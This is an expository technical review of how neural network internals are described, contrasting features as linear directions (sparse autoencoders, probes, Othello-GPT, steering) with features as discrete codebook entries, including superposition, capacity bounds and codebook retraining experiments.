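# Discrete Codebooks and Linear Directions as Descriptions of Neural Network Internals

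## Hidden states and two proposals for describing them

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, want to know what information a hidden state contains and how altering it would change the output. The raw numbers are little help because even a small language model can have a thousand of them at every layer for every word, all unlabeled and nearly all nonzero on every input. Most researchers therefore describe a hidden state as a mixture of directions, each present to some degree. A rival proposal from 2023 is to describe it as a few fixed vectors chosen from a finite list, with each vector in the list either present or absent.

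### Activation vectors in a transformer

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one position in the input. Most current language models are transformers, whose layout Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Suppose that such a model receives the text "The candle tipped over and the curtain caught" and has to predict the next word. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. This vector is the first state of the *residual stream*, a running total that the model keeps at every position. Each layer then makes two additions to the total:

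$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x_1, \dots, x), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention term is a sum over several *attention heads*, which move information between positions. At "caught", a head can give a large weight to the position of "candle" and add a transformed copy of that earlier state. Without this transfer, the state at "caught" would contain no information about the candle, and "a cold" would be as good a continuation as "fire". The *MLP block*, or feedforward block, works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the state. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

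A researcher can therefore take activation vectors from the residual stream, the output of a single head, the output of an MLP block, or inside that block. A description that suits one of these places may not suit another.

### Why single neurons are poor units

Describing the residual stream one number at a time makes little sense, because one could rotate all its vectors, build the opposite rotation into the matrices that take them as input, and get the same outputs from entirely different coordinates. Describing single coordinates makes more sense inside the MLP block, where the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the values that come out of this function.

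Some neurons do match a recognisable property of the input. Many others are *polysemantic*, which means that they fire for several unrelated things. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The leading explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, and does so by assigning them directions that are not at right angles. (A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents.)

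In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a nonlinear filter. When the features were often active together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

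The pentagon arrangement can make an absent feature appear to be present. Suppose the five features are fire, music, dogs, rain and football, in that order around the pentagon, each with a direction of length 1. The test for a feature is the dot product of the state with that feature's direction. If only fire is present, the test gives 1 for fire, 0.31 for its neighbours music and football, and −0.81 for dogs and rain. A filter with a threshold slightly above 0.31 then keeps only fire. But if fire and dogs are both present, their vectors add up to 0.62 times the direction for music. The test now gives 0.62 for music, which is absent, and only 0.19 each for fire and dogs. The arrangement is therefore useful only when such combinations are rare. It also makes the coordinates polysemantic. If fire lies along the first axis, the first number in the state is nonzero for all five topics and the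 second is nonzero for four of them.

Real layers have far more room than this, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But large models may not use that room as the toy network did. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what generalises from their small networks to real ones.

### A direction with a strength, or a code that is on or off

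If the unit is not the neuron, it has to be a pattern across many neurons. In the linear account, a feature is a direction in activation space, and a coefficient measures how strongly it is present. The state at "caught" might be 0.9 times a fire direction plus 0.4 times a household-objects direction, plus some others. In a story about a warm kitchen, the same fire direction might have a coefficient of 0.2.

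In the codebook account, the state is a sum of *k* vectors chosen from a finite list, the *codebook*. Each chosen vector, called a *code*, has its own fixed length, so the sum at "caught" either includes the whole fire code or omits it. The state for the warm kitchen cannot include a fifth of the fire code. It can include the whole code, leave it out, or include a different code that represents warmth.

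In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) proposed retraining networks with codebooks to make their hidden states easier to interpret. They contrasted features as directions with features as points. In a model trained on children's stories, for example, they found a code for fire, which was active in passages about explosions, smoke, and playing with matches or lighters.

The linear account is much more common. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the hypothesis by name in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and they observe that a large share of this literature assumes it to justify linear tools. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is true, since a working assumption can spread without anyone testing it. Before the codebook proposal appeared, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope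 Lens* (2022) had questioned whether a feature must be a single direction.

The usual tool for finding directions is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that learns to reconstruct the activation vectors of the model under study. Its dictionary contains many more directions than the layer has dimensions. It approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of these directions, with only a few weights well above zero. Training the autoencoder does not change the original model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a language model and reported that, by automated measures, the learned features were easier to interpret than directions found by other methods.

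*Vector quantization* produces codes by replacing a continuous vector with the nearest entry, or the nearest few, in a finite list. Similarly, a paint shop that stocks 500 colours might match a customer's shade to the closest one it has. The replacement discards a lot of information. Identifying one entry in a list of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, whereas storing a vector of 128 numbers takes 512 bits, even at only four bits each.

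### Older roots

The ideas behind both proposals predate transformers. In the 1980s, connectionist researchers wrote about *distributed representations*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them. Tamkin and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who wrote in 1990 that a single node's activation "may be uninterpretable in isolation".

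The idea that continuous states might correspond to a discrete list of states comes from work on recurrent networks in the same period. A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. A *finite automaton* does the same with a state from a short fixed list. For instance, the rule "accept any string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row" needs four states: the string so far ends in no 0s, ends in one 0, ends in two 0s, or has already broken the rule. If a recurrent network learns the rule, its hidden vectors might fall into four clusters.

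Giles, Miller and colleagues tested this idea in the early 1990s in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They divided the range of each hidden neuron into *q* equal intervals, so that a network with *N* hidden neurons had *q*<sup>*N*</sup> cells, and treated each cell that the network visited as a state. With *q* = 2 this amounts to rounding, so (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0), an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017). They then recorded which state followed which on each input symbol and merged redundant states. Networks with 6 and 10 hidden neurons yielded the exact ten-state automaton that had generated the training strings.

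However, the result depended on the size of the cells. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that the same network yields different automata at different values of *q*. Several of these may fit all the training data, so they needed an extra rule to choose among them. The method also scaled badly. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) tried it on a later type of recurrent network with 50 hidden neurons, trained on a language that needs five states. At the 50-second time limit, the procedure had produced about 4,500 states and had not finished. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used a finer method and obtained faithful automata for every language in a standard benchmark. They also found that training a network beyond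 the point of perfect performance compressed its state space, so the discreteness may depend partly on how long training lasts.

*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) describes earlier work that looked for linear functions from hidden vectors to automaton states and found them, provided that some states could share a label. A linear function can therefore read out discrete structure that a network has learned, so the success of either the discrete or the linear description is not evidence against the other.

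Vector quantization comes from signal processing, where engineers used it to compress data. It entered machine learning mainly through VQ-VAE, a 2017 autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it) with a quantized hidden state. Tamkin and colleagues placed a quantizer at every layer of networks built for other purposes.

### Readability, prediction and mechanism

Arguments about the two accounts often mix up three questions. The first is whether a description is *readable*, so that a person can look at its units and say what they stand for. The second is whether it *predicts* what the network will do, including after someone changes the network's state. The third is whether it gives the *mechanism*, the form in which the network itself computes.

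A ten-state automaton is easy to read and closely predicts a network trained on the same grammar, but the two don't match exactly. On all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, Giles and colleagues found that their networks usually misclassified less than 1%, while the correct automaton misclassified none. Wherever the two disagreed, the automaton was therefore right about the grammar but wrong about the network. In Omlin and Giles's experiments, networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.6% of random strings of 100 symbols. They attributed the increase to growing instability in the network's internal version of the automaton, a problem the automaton itself doesn't have. The error rate was no higher at 1,000 symbols, so a steady build-up of error cannot be the whole explanation. These networks most likely computed with continuous states that stayed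 close to a discrete scheme most of the time.

Codes require the same care. A code that is active near "matches" and "lighters" is readable, but that doesn't show that it affects the model's predictions. "Correlation isn't causation", as a Stanford AI Lab post on the codebook work puts it, so the researchers swapped active codes for others and found that the model's predictions shifted to match. This is good evidence that changing the codes changes the predictions. It is evidence about mechanism only for the network they tested, which they had retrained with codebooks so that the layers concerned could pass on only codes. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this means interpreting a new network rather than the original. The experiment therefore leaves open whether an ordinary network treats fire as something on or off, or as a matter of degree.

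The answer affects how researchers find and change features. Searching for fire with a code gives a yes or no, while searching with a direction gives a number. A value of 0.52 could mean that fire is present, that the model assigns it a probability of about half, or that the fire is small. Steering a story towards fire with a direction also requires choosing a strength, usually by trial and error. With codes, researchers can just replace another code with the one for fire.

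Codes are convenient, but they are worth using only if little is lost by discarding the strengths of features. If later layers respond to degree, a monitor that reports only that fire is present may give the same reading for a birthday candle and a burning house, even though the model treats the two quite differently. If later layers respond only to presence, much of the variation that a sparse autoencoder measures is noise, and an edit that gradually raises a feature's strength will have no effect until it reaches a threshold, where the effect will be large and sudden.

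## Features as directions: the linear account

In the linear account, the birthday candle and the burning house can share a fire direction and differ in how far their activation vectors extend along it. Write $x$ for the input text and $f(x)$ for the activation vector that a layer produces from it, a list of $d$ numbers. The claim is that

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M.$$

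The matrix $A$ is the *dictionary*. It has $d$ rows and $M$ columns, and each column $a_i$ is the direction for one feature. The dictionary is the same for every input, but the vector $z(x)$, which lists the strengths of the $M$ features, changes with the input. At most $k$ of these strengths are positive, and the rest are zero. For the text about the curtain, $z(x)$ would contain the 0.9 for fire, the 0.4 for household objects, a few other positive numbers, and many thousands of zeros.

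This formulation comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) and restricts only the step from features to activation vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that the features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input. For example, a model may need many layers to detect that a sentence is sarcastic, and then store the result along a single direction.

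Much of the claim's content comes from requiring $z$ to be sparse, meaning that most feature strengths are zero. Without this requirement, any $d$ linearly independent directions would work, because every vector of $d$ numbers is a weighted sum of them. One could also replace $A$ with $AB$ and $z$ with $B^{-1}z$, for any invertible matrix $B$, and get the same activation vectors from different "features". Sparsity rules out most of these replacements because mixing features usually makes zero strengths nonzero.

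### Adding features up and reading them out

The equation says how a layer stores features. Later layers must also be able to recover them. The same three authors, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, therefore distinguish *linear representation*, which is the equation above, from *linear access*. Linear access requires a probe vector $b_i$ for each feature such that

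$$\left|\langle b_i, f(x)\rangle - z_i(x)\right| < \varepsilon,$$

so that the dot product of the probe and the activation vector gives the feature's strength to within a small error $\varepsilon$.

The best probe for a feature need not point along the feature's direction. Suppose that a layer has two dimensions, with fire at (1, 0) and music at (0.6, 0.8). For a text about music alone, the dot product with the fire direction is 0.6 rather than 0. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for fire and 0 for music. In general, the reading for feature $i$ is $\sum_j z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle$, where $b_i$ is the probe for feature $i$, $a_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j$ is that feature's value. Each probe therefore has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but those directions need not be perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case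 in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and each probe is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's direction, yet the readout still works. This cannot happen if all the directions and probes have lengths close to 1.

A feature can thus have one vector for detecting it and another for adding it, and studies do not always distinguish the two. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show that these vectors transform differently under a change of coordinates. If every activation vector $h$ becomes $Th$, the direction $a$ used for adding the feature becomes $Ta$, while the probe $b$ used for detecting it becomes $T^{-\top}b$. Even a single vector can play two roles. In a study of how models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues computed one vector by subtracting one average activation vector from another. They added it to activations,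 which made its length matter, and in a separate experiment removed the component of each activation along it, which depends only on the vector's orientation. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but argue that they support different claims.

### Weak, strong and causal versions

Elhage and colleagues wrote that networks represent features of the input as directions, without specifying whether they meant all features. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two readings. In the weak form, "some or many" of the features a network uses are directions, and in the strong form, "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Lee and colleagues restated the strong form as a claim about all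 features, which is much easier to refute. Networks arrange some features, such as the days of the week, in a circle, and these contradict a claim about all features but not one about the vast majority.

Smith doubts the strong form mainly because a network's behavior may reflect knowledge that isn't stored anywhere as a feature. For example, a chess network might move its knights correctly because many small circuits together produce legal moves, even though no vector represents the rule. If so, listing every direction would not fully describe the network.

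Park, Choe and Veitch gave a more exact definition in 2023, based on pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues divide it into three forms. In the *subspace* form, the differences between paired words lie in a shared subspace. In the *measurement* form, a linear probe can read the concept, and in the *intervention* form, adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that these forms agree under a suitable inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

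Researchers have to choose such a rule because a language model's predictions do not determine one. The model scores each possible next word by the dot product of a context vector $\lambda(x)$ and a word vector $\gamma(y)$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix $T$ and all the context vectors by $T^{-\top}$ can change the angles between word vectors without changing any prediction. Park and colleagues' *causal inner product* defines the angles so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. In LLaMA 2 7B they found such directions for gender, translation and several other concepts, though not for the relation of part to whole. However, Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that random vectors can also be nearly perpendicular after a similar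 rescaling, so the right angles are weaker evidence than they first seemed.

These proofs apply only to the last layer, because they assume that the activation vector goes straight into the final dot product. Most probing and steering takes place at intermediate layers, where the remaining attention and MLP blocks can transform the vector non-linearly before it affects a prediction.

### Estimating the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder

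Researchers who want $A$ and $z$ for a real network have to estimate both from activation vectors. The *TopK* sparse autoencoder, which Peng and colleagues use, does so with

$$\hat z(x) = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(f(x)-b_{\text{dec}}))\big), \qquad \hat f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder subtracts an offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $f(x)$ and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which gives one number for each dictionary entry. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. With five entries and $k = 2$, TopK turns (2.1, 0.3, −0.8, 1.4, 0.2) into (2.1, 0, 0, 1.4, 0). The decoder multiplies each remaining number by the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, sums the results and adds the offset back. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the average squared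 distance between $f(x)$ and $\hat f(x)$. After training, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ estimate $A$, and $\hat z(x)$ estimates $z(x)$.

The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ act as probes and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ as directions, so the method assumes both linear representation and nearly linear access. If a network stored a feature in another form, training would still produce a dictionary, and researchers could not detect the mismatch from the dictionary alone. They also choose $k$, usually without knowing how many features are active in a typical text.

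### How many features fit in a layer

Superposition makes some interference between features unavoidable. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs to store $M$ features when at most $k$ are active at once and the readout must work for every such combination.

If the readout can be any procedure at all, older results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that

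$$d = O\!\left(k \log \tfrac{M}{k}\right)$$

dimensions are enough, meaning at most some constant times the expression in brackets. The procedure searches for the $z$ with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activation vector. This is an optimization problem, and a single neuron cannot solve it. For a linear readout, Garg and colleagues proved that

$$d = O_\varepsilon\!\left(k^2 \log M\right) \ \text{is enough, and} \quad d = \Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\tfrac{k^2}{\log k}\log\tfrac{M}{k}\right) \ \text{is necessary,}$$

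where $\Omega$ means at least a constant times the expression, and the constants depend on the permitted error. In both cases $M$ appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The difference is in $k$. Doubling the number of features active at once roughly doubles the dimensions needed for the general readout, but roughly quadruples them for the linear one.

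The proof that $k^2 \log M$ dimensions are enough assigns each feature a random direction. With that many dimensions, the dot products between different features' directions are very likely all below $\varepsilon/k$, so the interference from $k$ active features stays below $\varepsilon$. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that in too few dimensions some probe must respond to many other features by more than $\varepsilon/k$ each. Enough of these responses have the same sign that some combination of $k$ features pushes the error past $\varepsilon$.

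The bounds describe growth but are poor guides to actual sizes. With the constants in the proof, a million features with ten active at once and an error of 0.5 would need about 22,700 dimensions, several times the width of many language models. But the guarantee covers every combination of active features, even the worst. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, and nine such terms with random signs usually add up to only about 0.05. A real layer could therefore read out most combinations easily and fail on a few.

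Garg and colleagues also considered features that are either on or off, which a probe detects using a threshold. The same lower bound applies, even if the probe has a bias and an increasing activation function. Ignoring how strongly a feature is present therefore lets a layer represent only slightly more features, as long as the next layer reads them linearly.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues assume that $f(x) = Az(x)$ holds exactly, with at most $k$ features active, and work out what this implies for sparse autoencoders. They also assume that no combination of up to $2k$ directions comes close to cancelling out, so two different sparse vectors $z$ can't produce the same activation vector.

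Their first theorem concerns uniqueness. If the strengths vary freely enough within every combination of $k$ features, any dictionary smaller than the original that reproduces the activation vectors exactly must sometimes use at least $2k$ entries at once. A dictionary of any size must sometimes use at least $k$. Peng and colleagues call the features in the original, most economical dictionary *atomic*.

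A second theorem covers autoencoders too small to contain all the atomic features. An autoencoder with $m$ entries, trained with the right $k$ on suitably varied data, recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

Here $p_i$ is the proportion of inputs in which the feature is active, $T(m)$ is the sum of these proportions for all features outside the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. Larger autoencoders should thus recover the same common features as smaller ones and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, covering on the order of 100 features for an autoencoder with 10,000 entries if frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share. The third theorem extends the result to nested features, such as food and potatoes.

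These are risky predictions, because sparse autoencoders have a reputation for instability. Two trained on the same data from different random starts learn partly different features, and a broad feature in a small autoencoder often splits into narrower features in a larger one. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries, on 90 million texts processed by two embedding models, which convert each text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry autoencoders had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger one. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that does not use sparsity.

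The autoencoders recovered nested features best at the two largest sizes. The feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find at middle sizes and easier again at larger ones, as the theory predicts. But this dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders had the same $k$ as the largest, so splitting may result mainly from setting $k$ too low.

The results make it harder to dismiss the learned directions as accidents of training. They are less informative about language models in use, since Peng and colleagues did not test residual streams. They also do not show that feature strengths matter, because none of the three predictions tests the uniqueness theorem's assumption that strengths are graded. If every feature were only on or off, each combination of features would produce a single point, and the theorem would not apply.

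### Why networks might use directions

The most common argument for linearity is that networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a single neuron can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) quotes Nanda and colleagues, who write that matrix multiplication "can easily extract a different subset of linear features for each neuron". Elhage and colleagues add that a neuron that matches a template fires more strongly the better the match, which automatically gives the feature a graded strength. They also suggest that what a network learns about a direction in some contexts will carry over to new ones.

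This makes linear storage convenient but not necessary. The capacity results show that a linearly stored feature is easy to read only if few others are active, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that several layers together can build and read non-linear representations. Lee and colleagues describe a finding by Merullo and colleagues about the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. A linear map led from the subject of a relation to its object when the two often appeared together in the training data, as countries and capitals do, but it failed for rarer pairs, such as companies and their CEOs. Each model has the same matrices in both cases, so its training data must matter as well as its architecture.

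Another argument for the linear account is that the usual way of training a model to predict the next word promotes linear structure in the last layer, as Jiang and colleagues proved in 2024. If this were the main cause of linear features, they should be clearest in that layer. But Lee and colleagues find that experiments usually locate them in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why. In one 28-layer model, for instance, probing and steering for traits such as refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15.

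Normalization is sometimes offered as a third reason, but it does not show that each feature has its own direction. Most transformers rescale the activation vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP block, so doubling the whole vector hardly changes what the block receives. The information must therefore lie in the direction of the vector as a whole. Rescaling also complicates the idea of strength. A vector containing only fire at 0.2 and one containing only fire at 0.9 become almost identical, so a block can respond to the strength of fire only relative to whatever else the vector contains.

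### Othello and later cases

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to continue lists of moves with legal moves. Its input never included the board, yet a non-linear probe could read the state of each square from its activation vectors. Linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the network stored the board in a non-linear form.

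In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reached a different conclusion by changing the labels. They trained linear probes on the same eight-layer network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. The probes had these accuracies on 1,000 held-out games:

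| Probe | Earliest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state for each square and turn would give 61.8% accuracy. The new labels helped because a disc is black if it is mine on an odd turn or yours on an even one. No linear probe can compute this either-or pattern from separate directions for ownership and turn, but a two-layer probe can.

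Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network used these directions. They added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at every layer and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, changing a disc's owner reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier method, which repeatedly adjusted the activation vector using the non-linear probe, reduced it to 0.12. But the network probably has other ways of finding legal moves besides using the board, because in the second half of the game the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board.

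A smaller network shows why the intervention was needed. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the board from a one-layer Othello model, but that the model did not use this information to choose its moves, whereas a four-layer model with one attention head per layer did.

An Othello square has only three possible states, so the experiment supports directions but doesn't show that position along a direction has meaning. Other work involves values on a scale. According to Lee and colleagues, Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from LLaMA 2 and Pythia models. Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction", which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes as separating true from false statements across diverse topics. Templeton and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder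 feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing the feature's strength made the model write about the bridge.

Steering with directions is often unreliable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested it on 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat. He built each steering vector by averaging the differences between activations for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that did not. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, and he attributes failures to behaviours that a straight line approximates badly. Different prompt styles gave noticeably different vectors for the same behaviour, and these worked about equally well, which counts against the idea that each behaviour has a single direction.

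### The falsifiability objection

Such failures cannot refute the weak form. Lee and colleagues object that because it covers only "some" features, its defenders can always reply that the feature in question was not one of them. Smith later explained, in a discussion titled *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, that he had meant roughly that one can often find examples of linear directions. Few researchers would dispute that, but it gives no reason to expect the next feature studied to be linear.

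Othello also shows how redefining a feature can rescue the hypothesis. Linear probes for black and white failed, but Nanda and colleagues succeeded by probing for something else. They had good independent evidence for the new definition, since moving along the new directions changed the network's moves and some attention heads attended only to one player's turns. Without such checks, a researcher could reconcile the hypothesis with almost any result by redefining the features. Elhage and colleagues note that their examples of non-linear representations can count as linear ones "with more exotic features".

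Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers specify the model, layer, feature, dataset and permitted error for every claim. Researchers should also state whether the claim concerns the *formation* of a representation, which a linear readout can test, or its *use*, which requires an intervention to test. The one-layer Othello model passes the first test and fails the second. Lee and colleagues add that testing only linear methods can't rule out a non-linear method that would describe the same activations better. This risk is small when a linear probe classifies 99% of squares correctly, but much larger when a steering vector works only on average.

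## Features as codes: the codebook account

A fair test of the linear account needs a worked-out alternative. Tamkin and colleagues provided one in 2023, in a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. They called the usual view *features-as-directions* and their own *features-as-points*, in which each code conveys a single bit of information.

Tamkin and colleagues objected that in an ordinary network "no feature is ever truly off", which greatly increases the number of ways in which features can interact. Traditional software, by contrast, keeps separate pieces of information in separate variables. Programmers often *refactor* tangled code, rewriting it in a more orderly form that does the same job. Tamkin and colleagues wanted to refactor a trained network by retraining it with codebooks.

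### How a codebook layer works

Let $a$ be the activation vector that some part of the network has just produced, and let the codebook contain $C$ codes $c_1, \dots, c_C$ of the same dimension (usually $C$ = 10,000). The codebook layer first computes the cosine similarity between the activation vector and every code,

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|},$$

which depends only on the angle between them. It then takes the set $S$ of the $k$ codes with the highest similarity and passes on their plain sum in place of $a$:

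$$\hat a = \sum_{i \in S} c_i.$$

Suppose $k = 2$, the activation vector is (0.9, 0.4), and the codebook contains fire at (1.5, 0), household objects at (0.3, 0.4) and music at (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosines with the activation vector are 0.91, 0.87 and −0.22, so the layer outputs the sum of the fire and household objects codes, (1.8, 0.4). An activation vector a tenth as long, (0.09, 0.04), has the same cosines and gives the same output.

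The layer also scores each code separately, without checking how close the sum of the chosen codes is to the activation. For the activation vector (1, 1), the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to it exactly, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with it. If the codebook also contains (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), whose cosines are 0.99, the layer chooses those two and outputs (1.8, 1.8). Training therefore has to find codes that work well when chosen this way.

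Tamkin and colleagues gave each attention head in a transformer its own codebook, placed just before the matrix that maps the head's output into the residual stream. For an MLP block, the codebook comes after the block, before the output is added to the residual stream. They put no codebook on the residual stream because interrupting it makes deep networks hard to train. The residual stream is therefore the token's starting vector plus all the codes that earlier layers have added. If only the attention heads have codebooks, it also includes the continuous output of every earlier MLP block. A codebook makes one component's output discrete but may leave other routes through the network continuous.

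A codebook limits how much information a component can pass on. Choosing $k$ codes out of $C$, in no particular order, conveys at most

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \binom{C}{k} \right\rceil$$

bits. With 10,000 codes this gives 91 bits for eight active codes and 804 for a hundred. A vector of 1,024 numbers takes 16,384 bits at the usual 16 bits per number.

### Retraining the network

Tamkin and colleagues started from trained networks, inserted the codebooks, and continued training the network and the codes together. They minimized the sum of two losses:

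$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat a,\ \text{stop-gradient}(a)\big), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary language-modeling loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. The right-hand term is the mean squared distance between the codebook's output and its input. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this term the codes could keep growing and make training unstable. The stop-gradient makes this term move the codes towards the activation vectors without moving the activation vectors towards the codes. Without the stop-gradient, the retraining damaged the network's abilities.

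Gradient descent depends on how a small change in each number would affect the loss, but a small change in $a$ usually leaves the choice of codes, and so the output, unchanged. Tamkin and colleagues used a standard workaround called the *straight-through estimator*. When computing gradients, it treats the replacement of $a$ by $\hat a$ as if it had changed nothing, so the layers before the codebook can still learn. Only the chosen codes receive gradients, so a code that the network never chooses doesn't improve, which may be why most codes in some codebooks ended up unused.

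For a 24-layer language model with codebooks on its attention heads, starting from a trained network gave much higher next-token accuracy (46.2%) than starting from random weights (38.5%). The models that started from random weights had less training in total, so this does not rule out that a network could learn to use codes from scratch.

### A task with known features

Descriptions of a language model's features are hard to judge because nobody has a list of the true features. Tamkin and colleagues therefore built a dataset, TokFSM, from a finite-state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state leads with equal probability to 10 others, which they chose at random when they built the machine. A run through states 18, 00 and 39 becomes the digits 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, a model has to combine digits into states and learn which states can follow which.

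They trained transformers with four layers, four attention heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers, with these results:

| Codebooks on | *k* | Codes per codebook | Loss | Next-digit accuracy | State accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| attention | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
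| attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

State accuracy is the proportion of valid transitions in sequences that the model generates. Next-digit accuracy is low throughout because the machine picks each next state at random. A perfect model would predict the second digit of a state correctly about 69% of the time and the first digit only about a quarter of the time. The lowest possible loss is about 1.15 per digit, since a choice among ten equally likely states has an entropy of ln 10 and each state is written as two digits.

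With codebooks only on the attention heads, allowing a single active code per head barely affected performance, but the MLP blocks could still pass on continuous vectors. With codebooks on both, the model with one active code made an invalid transition more than a third of the time. Its next-digit accuracy fell by only about one point, so a model can be seriously damaged with little change in that measure. The model with 128 active codes nearly matched the original, but its codebooks were no longer tight bottlenecks. A choice of 128 codes out of 20,000 can convey about 1,110 bits, more than twice the number needed to store an MLP block's 128 outputs at four bits each.

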